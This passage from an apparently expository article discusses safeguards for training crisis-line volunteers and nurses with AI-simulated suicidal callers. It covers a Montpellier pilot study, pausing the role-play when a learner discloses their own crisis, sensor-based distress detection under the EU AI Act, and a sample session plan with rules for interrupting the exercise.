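For a conversational character, the nearest equivalent is a suicidal caller who suddenly hangs up. The volunteer will probably imagine that the caller then died by suicide. If the scenario's author wants this ending, the software should wait a few seconds and then tell the volunteer that the exercise is over and that the caller was scripted to hang up whatever the volunteer said.

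### Practising alone

Much of this protection depends on a facilitator who can see the learner. If a volunteer using the simulator at home at 11 p.m. starts to cry, the character will carry on with the conversation. Dong and colleagues note that even in live online teaching, other people's reactions are harder to read and immediate help is harder to get, and a learner talking to an AI character may have nobody else online.

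Students in Madsgaard and Svellingen's review feared being watched from behind a mirror and making mistakes in front of classmates. Learners who practise alone avoid both, and they can try again. Solitary practice may therefore reduce humiliation, but it may also make serious distress more likely to go unnoticed. El Hussein and Sheehan left screen-based simulation out of their analysis, so it does not show which effect is greater.

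#### The suicide safety planning pilot

In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) tested something close to solitary practice. Twenty nurses and nursing assistants in Montpellier, France, each spent 20 minutes typing to Sophie Moreau, a simulated 30-year-old in hospital after an aborted suicide attempt. They had to write a safety plan with her, setting out the warning signs of a crisis, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the home safer.

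Sophie ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now several generations old. After the conversation, the same model played Camille, a psychologist, and spent about ten minutes giving feedback against an 11-point marking scheme. Two human trainers introduced the session and helped with technical problems but did not intervene in the conversations.

| Rating out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|
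| Quality of the feedback | 8.35 |
| Would recommend it to other professionals | 8.3 |
| Resemblance to a human interaction | 7.55 |
| Emotional challenge | 6.16 |
| Discomfort | 5.21 |

Twelve participants described the experience as positive, three as positive with reservations and three as negative. Willingness to look after an actively suicidal patient rose from 6.65 to 7.75 (p = 0.03). The other four before-and-after ratings did not change significantly. With five comparisons, there is up to a 23% chance of at least one significant result by luck if the ratings are unrelated, so a larger study needs to confirm the increase.

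Nobile and colleagues take the moderate discomfort and the few stated concerns as signs that the simulator can be used confidently under normal educational oversight. I find that too optimistic. Discomfort was moderate on average, but the middle half of the ratings spanned six points. The participants worked in psychiatric units and had an average of six years' experience in mental health. A new crisis-line volunteer might find Sophie much harder to cope with. The researchers also did not follow up with participants to see whether the discomfort had gone.

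The ratings suggest that the automated debrief is useful for technique. But a system that can mark a learner's safety plan may not notice that the learner has gone quiet. Learners may also find it strange to hear about their mistakes from the system that was playing a suicidal patient a minute earlier. An automated debrief could at least ask how the learner is before giving feedback, and offer a conversation with a person.

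It seems wise for beginners to practise with their first simulated suicidal caller while a facilitator is present, and to practise alone only afterwards. The simulator can then restrict its hardest scenarios to hours when somebody is on duty. This is less convenient for volunteers who practise at night, unless the organization extends the duty hours to cover them.

### When a learner talks about their own crisis

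Halfway through a call, a volunteer tells the simulated teenager, "I feel like that too. I nearly did it last month." This may be a clumsy attempt at empathy or a real disclosure. The Montpellier pilot did not test such a case, so developers have to reason about what the system should do.

If a volunteer seems to be talking about their own distress during an exercise, the simulated character must not reply. A simulated suicidal teenager might respond with more despair, and if the language model switched to counselling, the volunteer would be unsure who was speaking. The software should pause the role-play and show a plain message outside it: "The exercise is paused. Were you talking about yourself just now?" The volunteer could then choose to speak to someone immediately, stop and get a call later, or say that the remark was part of the exercise.

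Asking the learner is a good way to handle the ambiguity. A wrong guess takes only a few seconds of their time, so the software can react to weak signals. It should give the most weight to the learner's first-person statements, since questions about suicide are part of the exercise. Some courses will need a different setting because learners are supposed to talk about themselves, as in a lesson on therapist self-disclosure.

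If a learner asks for help, a person has to provide it. The software should connect the learner to the staff member on duty and show the local emergency and crisis numbers in case that person doesn't answer. If the learner describes an immediate danger, or stops responding after a disclosure, the staff member should phone the learner and follow the organization's emergency procedure. The simulator therefore needs a current phone number for each learner, which is easy to overlook when learners sign in with only an email address.

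Learners should know beforehand what will happen if they disclose a welfare concern during a simulation, including when staff would have to involve somebody else. Otherwise, they may feel tricked after speaking honestly. The scoring module should exclude the disclosure, and teachers who grade the course should not see it. A welfare record may still be necessary, but the people responsible for welfare should keep it separate from the training transcript.

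Before release, testers should act out disclosures a learner might make, as well as provoke the character. They can include indirect ones, such as "at least you've got someone to ring", and check how many the software misses. A help button that is always visible gives the learner another way to get help when detection fails.

### Sensing distress from the body

Sensors could in principle detect that a learner's heart is racing even as they keep typing calmly. A 2026 study tried this with 11 active-duty police officers in Canada. Each wore a virtual-reality headset with a mask that measured facial muscle activity, and a device that measured signals such as heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. The officers met a virtual person with symptoms of early psychosis, and the encounter escalated or calmed down depending on what they did.

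The officers' heart rates were higher during the scenario than at rest, and some facial muscles responded most strongly when they reached the door. Officers who drew their weapons in the de-escalation version showed more signs of unpleasant emotion, while the others reacted in more varied ways. In an earlier study, *Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives*, Muñoz, Lavoie and Pope (2024) recorded heart and skin responses from ten tactically trained officers during sessions of 7 to 12 minutes.

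A trainer could use such recordings in a debrief to ask an officer what happened at the door. But 11 people are far too few to establish a normal response, and a fast heartbeat may accompany useful stress as easily as harm. In Khanduja's trial, doctors reported more anxiety after a simulated death, but levels of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva showed no significant difference.

#### What the EU allows

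Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The rule covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or heartbeat, so it does not apply to software that looks for a disclosure in typed words. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

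The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which are not binding, exclude general monitoring of stress at work from the exception. A hospital therefore could not justify measuring stress in every trainee's voice simply by saying it was for their wellbeing.

The same guidelines do allow emotion recognition in educational role-play if the results cannot affect the learner's evaluation or certification. For training at work, the results must also be kept from human resources staff and must not affect promotion or the employment relationship. A simulator might therefore show a nurse a private graph of her reactions, but it could not add "stayed calm" to her score. Even the private graph needs legal advice, and asking "How are you doing?" is cheaper and usually more informative.

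### A session with a suicidal caller

The following plan is for a hypothetical crisis-line course. One facilitator supervises up to four volunteers, who speak to the same simulated caller on separate headsets. The caller, Jo, is 24 and has thought about how to die but has not decided to do it. A counsellor is on duty by phone.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| One week before | Volunteers read the notice and choose Jo, another caller or a private conversation. |
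| 0–10 minutes | The facilitator explains the aim, how far Jo will go, who can read the transcript, and that nobody will grade the call. |
| 10–12 minutes | Everyone tries the pause and stop buttons. |
| 12–27 minutes | Volunteers talk to Jo. The software ends the call after 15 minutes at most. |
| 27–32 minutes | The screen says that Jo is fictional and the call is over. Volunteers take off their headsets and have a short break. |
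| 32–42 minutes | Anyone who wants to describes how the call felt. |
| 42–57 minutes | The group discusses how each volunteer asked about suicide and what Jo's answers revealed. |
| 57–62 minutes | Each volunteer picks one thing to try next time. The facilitator gives out the contact details again. |
| 62–65 minutes | Volunteers privately answer whether they feel all right to leave and whether they want a call. |
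| Two days and two weeks later | A named person sends a short message and phones anyone who reports continuing distress. |

The 30-minute debrief follows Weiss's minimum. The call is slightly shorter than the Montpellier conversations because these volunteers are beginners. The other timings are judgements that an organization should adjust after a pilot.

The facilitator and the software also need to agree on when to interrupt:

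| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A volunteer presses stop, asks to stop or takes off the headset | The call ends at once, and the volunteer does not have to explain. |
| A volunteer shakes, breathes rapidly, cries or seems frozen | The facilitator pauses the call and quietly asks whether to continue. If the volunteer is unsure, the call ends. |
| A volunteer says nothing for a minute | The software alerts the facilitator, who looks before interrupting, because silence can be good listening. |
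| A volunteer mentions their own suicidal thoughts | The software freezes Jo. The facilitator stops the whole exercise, stays with the volunteer and phones the counsellor. |
| Jo names a method, blames the volunteer or begins an attempt | The software ends the call, and the facilitator explains that the character malfunctioned. |

A volunteer who stops early can choose whether to join the debrief, and can try a milder caller another day. Anyone who says they are not all right to leave talks to the counsellor before going home, and the facilitator stays until that conversation ends.
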